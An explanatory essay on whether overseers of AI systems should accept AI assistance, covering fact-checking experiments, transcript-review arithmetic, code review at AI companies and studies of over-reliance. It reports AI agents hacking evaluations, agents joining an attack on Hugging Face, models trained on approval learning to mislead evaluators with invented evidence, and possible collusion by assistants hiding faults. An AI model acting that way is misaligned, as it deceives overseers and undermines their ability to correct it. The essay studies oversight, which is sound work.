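# When Oversight of AI Systems Should Refuse AI Assistance and When It Cannot

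## The question and the kinds of help an overseer can accept

Oversight of an AI system means judging what the system produces or does and acting on that judgement by correcting the system in training, holding back its release or stopping it when it misbehaves. The overseer is the person or team that judges, and the evaluated model is the system they judge. Overseers used to read the material themselves, but many now use an assistant, an AI system that helps them judge the evaluated model. The assistant may be the evaluated model itself, a related model or an unrelated one. Some researchers think this help makes oversight unreliable, while others think oversight is no longer possible without it.

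Scalable oversight is the usual name for research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge well alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) uses "amplified oversight" instead, because "scalable" can also mean just handling many cases. The distinction is worth keeping because an overseer may face work that is too hard to judge, or easy work in quantities that no team could read.

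### What overseers do

Developers train chat models partly on ratings. A rater reads a question and the model's answer and marks the answer good or bad, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers raters liked. A rater who approves a false but convincing sentence therefore helps teach the model to write more such sentences. In the task that Jain and colleagues studied at Google DeepMind, the rater sees one sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini and decides whether it is accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, or needs no source. Raters without AI help looked things up online and checked about 25 sentences an hour.

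Before a release, the overseer wants to know what the model can do and how it tends to behave. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend) that can block even the company's own use of a new model. Many such tests produce a score, and someone has to check how the model got it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way.

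Overseers have the most to read when they oversee AI agents, which are models that work through many steps by running commands and using tools. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's actions and reasoning. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to examine, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for each other. The investigators used around $400,000 of credits for running AI models and gave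 much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

### Five grades of help

The fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues built works in stages, which makes it convenient for comparing degrees of help. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, picks out quotations, reasons about what they show and finally rates the sentence. It repeats this process 50 times, takes the most common rating, and reports the share of usable runs that agree with that rating as its confidence. The researchers could show a rater all of this output or only parts of it, and a rater who sees the later stages has less left to judge.

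| Kind of help | What the tool does | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software with fixed rules | Highlights chosen words, sorts and counts | Everything that calls for judgement |
| AI search | Chooses queries, finds pages, selects quotations | What the evidence shows, and the verdict |
| AI critique | Points out a supposed flaw and argues for it | Whether the objection holds, and the verdict |
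| AI verdict shown to a person | Labels the output, often with reasons and a confidence figure | Whether to accept the label |
| AI verdict with no person involved | Labels the output, and the label stands | Nothing in the individual case |

Refusing AI assistance, in the strict sense, means giving up every row but the top one, unassisted review, in which people judge without AI but may use ordinary software. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar scale for the people who grade search engines. It keeps aids such as highlighting terms the assessor has chosen, or placing similar documents next to each other, on the human side because they can run on simple heuristics that need no training.

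Web search is a borderline case. Jain and colleagues count their raters as unassisted although the raters searched the web, and search engines have long used machine learning to rank pages. A sensible way to apply the rule is to treat the search engine as a tool like any other if the rater wrote the query and picked the passage, and to count the rater as assisted if a model did.

Summaries are also an awkward case. Faggioli and colleagues class them as assistance, well short of a verdict, and a summary need not contain any judgement of quality. But a rater can open a quoted page to check whether the quotation is fair, and can't tell from a summary alone what it leaves out. When someone has 1,300 transcripts to review, a summary leaves out nearly everything in them. The table ranks help by how much judgement it takes over, so the ranking is only a rough guide to how much harm the help can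 do.

### The argument for refusing

The case against AI help rests on three premises:

1. A check is worth having only if it does not share the faults of what it checks.
2. AI help brings such faults into the check.
3. People can do the work without AI help.

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) argues against using a language model to write the answer key for tests of search systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a yearly comparison of these systems, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). For each test question, a person reads the documents that the competing systems return and marks each one relevant or not, and these marks become the answer key. Soboroff argues that no system can score higher than the key itself. Suppose that ten documents answer a question and that a language model, writing the key, recognises eight of them. A better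 system that returns all ten scores 80%, because two of its correct hits count as errors, while a system that copies the model scores 100%. Developers also build the same language models into the search systems, so the model grades its own work, and a later, better model looks worse than the older one that wrote the key.

People at TREC manage without AI assistance. A typical search task takes six contractors two to four weeks. Faggioli and colleagues report that one earlier round involved more than 86,000 documents and 700 hours of reading, or about half a minute per document, and cost about $15,000.

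Soboroff grants that a human answer key also has a ceiling, because a system loses marks for finding what the human assessor missed. Refusing AI help therefore fixes the ceiling at human level, which is suitable as long as the systems are meant to match human judgement. Neither the human key nor the machine-written one can show when a system does better than its assessors.

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applies the same reasoning to answers written by AI systems. A judge that shares training data or design with the system it grades may reward text for sounding like a language model's, and in Dietz's view this has nothing to do with how good the judge is. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) raises a related worry in abstract terms, treating every evaluator as a way of sorting possible inputs into groups whose members the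 evaluator cannot tell apart. Certifying that one evaluator sorts finely enough requires another that sorts more finely, and nobody has certified that one. An agent can sometimes learn that its supervisor distinguishes two cases that look identical to the agent, but it cannot learn from this that the supervisor's answers on them are right. The same holds for human evaluators, so the result gives no reason to prefer people, but it does give reason to doubt that adding another AI judge will settle the matter.

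Neither Soboroff nor Dietz refuses everything that the strict rule excludes. Soboroff would consider letting a model follow the human assessor and look for mistakes, or supply noisy training data. Dietz has experts write down the pieces of information that a good answer must contain, and lets a language model search thousands of answers for them. Each match is an AI verdict that a person may never see, but the experts set the standard. Both reject letting a machine set the standard, and Dietz also rejects showing people the machine's verdict before they have formed their own.

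### The argument for accepting help

The opposing case also has three premises:

1. The output exceeds what people can read or understand.
2. Output that nobody examines is not overseen.
3. Some AI help makes people catch more faults than they would catch alone.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis in the Hugging Face investigation, holds this view without much enthusiasm. In a post published with the findings, he says there was too much data to understand events without relying heavily on AI tools, and he half-jokingly calls the effort a "slop-vestigation". The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents under investigation, and they often wrote reports that were wrong, overconfident or hard to follow. The team checked the most important claims by hand but still missed parts of the story that it now considers central until its third visit, when OpenAI supplied a much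 fuller set of transcripts. Greenblatt thinks the team got the overall story in the end. He also thinks the difficulty of overseeing agents is growing faster than the help that better AI provides.

"Read or understand" joins two claims that need different evidence. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. A company willing to pay and wait can address a volume problem by hiring more reviewers, but more reviewers of the same ability help much less when none of them can understand the work.

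An overseer can also examine output without reading all of it. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of an organisation's research contributions would fail an inspection, inspecting 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since the chance of missing every time is 0.75^17, or under 1%. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 inspections. Random sampling therefore works for common faults, but it is unlikely to find a single act of sabotage among thousands of runs.

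The two arguments contradict each other only on whether people can do the work without AI, and the answer varies by task. People demonstrably mark search results for TREC, but nobody has offered to read the Hugging Face transcripts unaided. The remaining premises can all be true together. Suppose an overseer catches 40 of 100 faults alone and 60 with an assistant, but the 60 include only 30 of the original 40 because the assistant marked the other ten as correct. The assistant has added its own errors to the review and still raised the total. Whether the result is better depends on what those ten faults were. Neither argument addresses this question, and both need an answer to it before their conclusions follow.

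### Four reasons for refusing, and what would remove them

The premise that AI help brings faults into a check covers several different worries. People also refuse AI help for a reason unrelated to faults in the assistant.

The most obvious worry is that the assistant makes mistakes, as Greenblatt's did. Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. Dietz argues that this happens because people who see the machine's answer before forming an opinion tend to accept it without much scrutiny. Possible remedies are a more accurate assistant, a rule that the person judges first, and help in a form that the person can check. For example, bare quotations caused less over-reliance among Jain and colleagues' raters than labels and confidence scores did.

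An assistant that is nearly always right can still be a poor check if it errs where the evaluated model errs. Faggioli and colleagues use the example of whether lemons cure cancer. If the evaluated model learned a false answer from the web, an assistant trained on the same pages may well approve it, however accurate it is on other questions. Mistakes that two judges tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. Faggioli and colleagues suggest training the judges on different data.

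An assistant might also deceive the overseer by detecting a fault in the evaluated model and hiding it, which researchers call collusion. Testing the assistant's accuracy is a weak defence, because a deceptive assistant could do well on the tests and still hide faults when it mattered. The overseer needs either good grounds for trusting this particular assistant or help it can check without trusting the assistant. Greenblatt's team had no strong reason to think its analysis agents would sabotage the work, and he lists this among the favourable circumstances that may be missing next time. His team needed AI help, but in a case where this reason for refusing it hardly applied.

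People who rely on AI may lose the skill to judge without it, and this reason for refusing help would hold even if the assistant were flawless. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and did not make them significantly more efficient on average. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose their replies. If those people cannot explain the work, releases that depend on it stop until they can. The auditors may also prepare with AI, provided that they can defend their judgement from their own understanding.

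These remedies conflict. An overseer who worries mainly about mistakes will want the most capable assistant available. That is often the evaluated model itself or a closely related one, which is the worst choice for anyone worried about correlated errors or collusion. An older, weaker model may be easier to trust but will miss more. The better the assistant is on every count, the less practice the overseer gets.

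## How far people can get without AI help

Refusing AI assistance makes sense only where people can do the work without it. They may fall short because there is more material than they can read, or because they read all of it and still do not see what is wrong.

### A million transcripts

Suppose a company's AI agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts, and 100 of them record something harmful, such as an agent copying data it had no permission to take. Reviewers without AI pick transcripts at random and spend ten minutes on each. Call the share of harmful transcripts p, here 1 in 10,000. By the same reasoning as in Bodkin and colleagues' inspection example, the chance that n random readings include at least one harmful transcript is

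1 − (1 − p)^n

| Transcripts read | Hours of reading | Chance of at least one harmful transcript | Harmful transcripts read, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 500 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | about 1,700 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 (all of them) | about 167,000 | 100% | 100 |

Five thousand hours is about a year's work for three people. If they read 30,000 transcripts in that time and find nothing harmful, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are harmful, which is useful to know before a release. But the same work does very little to stop each harmful act, because on average 97 of the 100 harmful transcripts stay unread.

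The total number of transcripts doesn't appear in the formula, so reaching 95% takes about 30,000 readings whether the company has a million transcripts or a billion, provided the rate of harm is the same. A harm ten times rarer takes about ten times as many readings.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer who reads a harmful transcript recognises it. If harmful transcripts are hard to recognise and the reviewer misses half of them, p is in effect halved, and the same 95% takes 60,000 readings and 10,000 hours.

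Unassisted reviewers may still use ordinary software, and a crude filter can save them most of the work. Suppose a fixed rule, such as a search for commands that delete logs, picks out 20,000 transcripts that include 60 of the 100 harmful ones. Then 3 in 1,000 of the selected transcripts are harmful, and reading 1,000 of them at random, which takes about 170 hours, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the rule misses the other 40 harmful transcripts, including any in which an agent deletes its logs in an unusual way.

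Reading everything would occupy about a hundred people for a year. A large AI company could afford that if the pile stopped growing.

### How fast the pile is growing

As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share passed 90% in September, and from July to September each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the company's stock-market filing, as summarised in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If reviewing an engineer's code took an hour a day in 2024, it would now take more than 45 hours a day at the same pace.

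The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, no longer tries to keep up with code review by hand. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the team's aim as the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or of changes the team has to undo. People still approve changes according to risk (InfoQ, *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code*, 2026), but nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). Counting incidents and undone changes is a reasonable measure of success for ordinary bugs but a poor guide to hidden faults, because nobody records an incident or undoes a change over a fault they haven't noticed.

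At OpenAI, an AI model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) justify this on the grounds that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. Their reviewer can search the whole codebase and run the code, and it leaves comments for the author of the change. They tuned it to raise few false alarms, accepting that it would miss some real faults, because engineers ignore a tool that raises many. It comments on 36% of the changes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes alone. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people.

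Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model, and that in their tests the reviewer found more of the known faults in human-written code than in code written by the model. They worry that teams will start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. People also review the code that OpenAI ships directly to devices or the web, according to Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software. But OpenAI also offers the reviewer to outside customers, and by October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 of their changes a day. Checking that many by hand, at ten minutes each, would take over 2,000 people working eight hours every day.

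On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, presenting solutions or partial progress on 372 open mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the construction it broke. Fourteen more manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), call normal for work at the frontier.

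Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT computing, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. Checking a result costs far more. Even at only a week per manuscript, one referee would need about 15 years to check all 722. A referee who picked 50 of them at random would have had about a 19% chance of including at least one of the three that OpenAI withdrew. About 42% of the results came with proofs that a computer can check, which reduces the work for human referees, but somebody still has to understand the results before anyone can build on them. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that the real shortage is of the attention this requires, because a theorem joins shared knowledge only after mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed it.

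### Reading the work and missing the fault

Mathematicians could in principle read the 722 manuscripts in a few years, but they might not understand them. In an article quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He tried to read the paper and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin.

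*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on this limit, tests whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training on ratings described earlier, a second model learns to predict what human raters will approve, and the model being trained learns to score well with this predictor.

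The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem. The researchers had people judge outputs from before and after the training, on 250 questions per task, and did not tell them which was which. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

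The researchers tried two rewards on the reading task, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available, because they had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Faulty outputs accepted, before and after |
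|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up worse than a coin toss, which would give 50% wrong verdicts. The models had barely improved at the tasks but had become better at defending wrong answers, with invented or selectively chosen evidence and arguments that were now internally consistent. The faulty programs became harder to follow, so the students relied on their own tests, and some of these programs passed every one. The evaluators spent at least as long on the outputs of the trained models, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

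This is less clear evidence about people's abilities. The passages in the reading task were about 5,000 tokens long, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. People had three minutes, so the task tested how they coped with the length of the text as well as its difficulty. The programming task separates the two better. The models were also small even for 2024, and they misled people far less when the researchers rewarded correctness instead of predicted approval. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on flawed approval hides faults, but it doesn't show that a model becomes harder to judge merely by becoming more capable.

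Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's mathematics, but few can spot one in doctoral-level work. A book summary that is gibberish is easy to recognise as bad, but judging a fluent one may require reading the book. As models improve, the obvious mistakes disappear first, leaving the ones that take longest to find.

In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz says that OpenAI hired very experienced software engineers to judge its AI reviewer's comments, and that they found it very hard to tell whether a comment was right when the code was not their own. Trębacz had the same trouble with familiar code, and more than once dismissed a comment, then realised only after an hour of investigating that the model was right. These accounts come from one company and include no error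 rates to compare with those of Wen and colleagues, but they concern stronger models and more skilled judges.

The UK government's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems. One reason is that current models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. The institute doubts that this will last, because developers may move to models that reason in their internal state. Even a skilled reader would then have only the model's actions to go on.

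### What experts, time and votes can add

Wen and colleagues used generalists and students as evaluators and gave them very little time. A serious defender of unassisted review would choose more qualified reviewers and give them longer. The study's own answer key supports this approach, because three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer to each reading question. They worked out the answer themselves instead of weighing a model's argument for one, and any reviewer can do the same. At 15 minutes each, three to five readers need 45 to 75 minutes per question, or 15 to 25 times the three minutes the evaluators had. Much of the difficulty in this experiment therefore came from how little reviewer time each question received.

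Without AI help, harder work takes people much longer to check, and past some point extra time helps little. Referees spent years checking the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and would say only that they were 99% sure of it, according to a project page on Reservoir, an index of software for the proof language Lean. The mathematician who wrote the proof then spent the next decade getting a computer to verify every step.

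Experts with plenty of time also miss faults in ordinary work. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports a search for counterexamples to claims in mathematics papers posted online. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, about 6% had an error serious enough that a central claim needed reworking, and another 30% had an error with a simple repair. Their authors knew the subject and had no deadline. Of 137 papers from August and September, only two (1.5%) had a serious error. Colleagues had told Gehrunger that they now check drafts with an AI model before posting them. That may explain the drop, though two papers is a small count and other things may have changed too.

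Majority votes help only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on the case at hand. The calculations here use figures from Wen and colleagues and assume that three evaluators vote and make their mistakes independently. On the programming task, one evaluator caught about 70% of the faulty programs before the training, and a vote of three would catch 79%. After the training, one evaluator caught 52% and three would catch 53%. On the reading questions in the first row of the table, one evaluator caught 35% after the training and three would catch only 28%, because a vote amplifies whichever way most people lean. Voting can correct random mistakes, but it makes the results worse when a convincing argument has misled most of the voters.

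Practice ought to help reviewers resist that kind of argument. A reviewer who has learned that a certain model invents quotations will check the quotations first. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators some warm-up examples but did not try to teach them the trained models' habits, so doing that may recover some of the lost accuracy. But this skill is specific to one model. Retraining can change the model's habits, and the reviewer then has to learn the new ones from mistakes that someone else has already found.

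### Deploying at the pace of review

An overseer can also reduce the amount of material to review. If the company in the example ran its agents 10,000 times instead of a million, reading every transcript would take about 1,700 hours, or a month for ten people. A person would then read every harmful transcript before the company decided whether to expand, which makes this the strongest form of unassisted review. It is also the simplest, because the company only has to limit its runs and pay the reviewers.

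A small trial may miss rare harms. If a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 runs contain no harmful one, in which case even careful readers would find nothing. A company that relies on small trials to find rare harms therefore has to keep reading transcripts as it grows, so it can grow only as fast as it can hire readers. Fifty people who each read 10,000 transcripts a year can cover 500,000 runs a year. Beyond that, the company must stop growing, leave some runs unread, or use AI.

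Stopping is a real option, and people inside the industry are discussing it. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has called for a slowdown in AI development while remaining one of the leading developers. The Foretellix CTO Blog's *v and v takes on pacing the frontier* describes a letter called "Pacing the frontier" and a follow-up proposal, which came after recent incidents with frontier models and set out ways to slow the development of such models while making them safer.

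Slowing down does more harm in some kinds of work than in others. An unread proof can wait five years without doing damage, so mathematicians can take DeMillo and Lipton's view and decline to count a result until people have digested it. The loss is whatever others would have built on it in the meantime. Delays harm a company sooner if it uses agents for everyday work. Codex users used to choose between a setting in which a person frequently had to approve the agent's actions and one with hardly any oversight. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a third setting, in which a separate AI agent approves or refuses the actions that would take Codex outside its restricted workspace. OpenAI says that sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the AI reviewer still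 catches many of the actions people would want stopped. Someone whose agent now stops once a day would have faced about 200 stops a day under manual approval, which would take nearly seven hours at two minutes each.

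## How AI advice changes the judgement of the person advised

Most overseers who accept AI help keep the final decision for themselves. Being free to disagree with the assistant guards against its mistakes only if they do disagree when it is wrong.

### What average accuracy hides

Jain and colleagues measure under-reliance and over-reliance by sorting cases according to whether the assistant was right. Under-reliance is the share of cases that people get wrong even though the assistant was right. Over-reliance is how much less accurate people with the assistant are than people without it on the cases the assistant got wrong. The comparison with unassisted people is necessary because people might have got a hard case wrong even without the assistant.

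Suppose the assistant is right on a share a of all cases. If people with advice are right on a share R of those cases and on a share W of the rest, their average accuracy is

a × R + (1 − a) × W

Under-reliance is the error rate of assisted people on the cases the assistant gets right. Over-reliance is how much less accurate assisted people are than unassisted people on the cases the assistant gets wrong. A good assistant gets few cases wrong, so assisted people's accuracy on those cases can fall sharply with almost no effect on their average accuracy.

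Take an invented example in which an AI is right on 95% of cases. People alone are right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is. With its advice they are right on 90% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. Over 1,000 cases, this gives:

| | People alone | People with advice | Accepting every AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, final verdict right (of 50) | 35 | 20 | 0 |
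| AI right, final verdict wrong (of 950) | 285 | 95 | 0 |
| All right verdicts (of 1,000) | 700 | 875 | 950 |

Average accuracy rises from 70% to 87.5%, but the share of AI errors that people catch falls from 70% to 40%. The AI is right in 950 cases and wrong in 50, and a human check can improve on it only in those 50. A company that measured only average accuracy would still call the assistant a success. Someone who approves everything without reading it, as in the last column, has higher average accuracy than either group but catches no errors.

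The share of errors caught can't be the only measure either, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches them all. In the example, people alone wrongly contradict the AI 285 times, and advice cuts this to 95. Whether that is worth 15 more missed errors depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The two groups do equally well if a missed error is about 13 times as harmful as a needless objection (190 fewer objections divided by 15 more misses). For small slips in a chatbot's answers, the advised reviewers are probably the better choice. For sabotage in code that a company is about to release, the ratio could be far above 13, and the unassisted reviewers would then be better despite their lower average.

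Measuring W takes many cases. A test of 200 cases would contain only ten AI errors, and the difference between catching seven and catching four could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 40% in the share of errors caught, an overseer needs about 40 AI errors for each group of reviewers, which means about 800 cases with known answers.

### Quotations, reasons and verdicts

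Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers took the majority's view as correct. Their AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task, was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people they hired through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, were right 75.1% of the time on their own. Taking the most common rating among several people raised this to 80.6%.

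The AI was much less accurate when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore gave these 280 sentences to people and kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638. This division of work, called routing, brought accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people also had help from the assistant.

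To find the best kind of help, the researchers compared ten conditions, each with its own group of about 70 people. One group had no assistant. Eight groups saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the last saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These are the results for five of the ten conditions on the 280 sentences, counting each person's rating separately:

| What raters saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
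|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.)

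Only one of the nine versions, the one with search results and quotations, raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Reasoning and verdicts helped people even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people who saw them scored about 16 points lower than people who had no help. These two effects nearly cancel in the overall score of 69.8%, which makes it look harmless.

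Raters followed the assistant's wrong advice even though the screen warned them that its output could be misleading. Some groups did so even though they also saw its confidence, which was never above 62% on these sentences. Showing only the assistant's verdict, without reasons or a confidence figure, lowered accuracy less, and that drop was small enough to be due to chance.

Quotations probably worked because the assistant was better at finding information than at drawing conclusions from it. In a sample output about whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, one quotation gives the vitamin C in 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 mg, and another gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg. A rater can compare those numbers unaided. If the AI had compared them wrongly, showing its reasoning would have given the rater a fluent argument for the wrong conclusion alongside the two correct numbers.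 The software checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so raters did not have to trust the AI to quote accurately.

Jain and colleagues point out a gap in this explanation. They sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, so the "wrong" group includes sentences for which the AI had found good evidence. The 64.0% therefore shows that quotations did no harm when the verdict was wrong, but it is weaker evidence of their effect when the quotations themselves are misleading.

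Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Among unassisted raters, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so they evidently tried harder. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus. Every version of the assistance also made raters slower.

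The best result, 91.3%, came from a combination that beat both people and AI on average accuracy, but it gave people no chance to catch more than half of the AI's errors. The AI's accuracy figures imply about 236 errors in the 1,918 sentences, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people saw. The other 125 or so were in sentences that nobody checked because the AI was confident about them. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, which tends to inflate it.

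### After the raters had practised

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, many of whom had by then done a lot of fact-checking. Unassisted individuals were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly better than the earlier group had done with quotations.

Quotations no longer made a reliable difference to these raters. The complete output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made them worse, at 70.0% against 74.1% for people working alone. A plausible reason is that practice had taught people to find good sources, which was the useful part of the assistant's help, while its wrong verdicts remained as misleading as before. The more capable raters may also have been the ones who kept coming back, which would explain part of the improvement.

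The researchers acknowledge that practice may also explain some of the two-point gain over unassisted routing in the 91.3% result, since they had opened that experiment to all earlier participants to collect enough ratings for majority votes. In the later round, routing with practised raters reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations. An assistant that passes a trial with beginners can thus be useless or harmful to the same people a few weeks later, and a company would have to repeat the trial to find out.

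### An early success, re-examined

The first experiments of this kind gave more encouraging results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The experimenters choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experimenters check those answers with experts or an answer key. The design imitates a future in which models know more than their overseers, while still letting the experimenters check the results.

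Bowman and colleagues, most of them then at Anthropic, tested people on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from specialised exams. The other was about short stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. They could question a chat model however they liked. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

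The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions each. The researchers also left out one person from each group, because those two did too well unaided for the design to make sense. One scored 84% on the exam questions, where the remaining four averaged 57%, and the other scored 89% on the stories, where the remaining four averaged 49%. Both beat the model. Leaving them out was reasonable in a study of people who know less than the model, but someone hiring for a real oversight job would have chosen those two.

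In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined the conversations from this experiment. On the exam questions, people sent more messages on average when they got the answer wrong (5.6) than when they got it right (4.5). A repeat of the experiment found a wider gap, 5.8 against 3.6. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, longer conversations might have led to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest instead that people often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

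People can outscore both the model and their unaided selves by using the model's answers only where they don't know their own. Suppose a person answers four-option questions, knowing 40% of the answers and guessing the rest, and scores 55%. If a model that is right on 75% of questions supplies the answers the person doesn't know, together they score 40% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%. That is 10 points above the model and 30 above the person, roughly the pattern that Bowman and colleagues found. But the person has not detected any errors by examining the model's answers. They catch its mistakes only on questions they could already answer, and a better model will make fewer mistakes on those questions.

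The message counts fit this account but do not prove it. Hard questions could cause both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if cross-examination helped. On the stories, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy, and Recchia and colleagues accept that their explanation doesn't cover that half of the result. People reading a story in a hurry may have contributed something the model lacked, such as a better sense of what a passage meant.

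### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions that ordinary people probably could not answer. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Each had two possible answers. The AI answered exactly three-quarters of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

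In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and answered again. They could not search the web. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from the AI. Here too, people who knew they could earn a bonus did no better than those who didn't.

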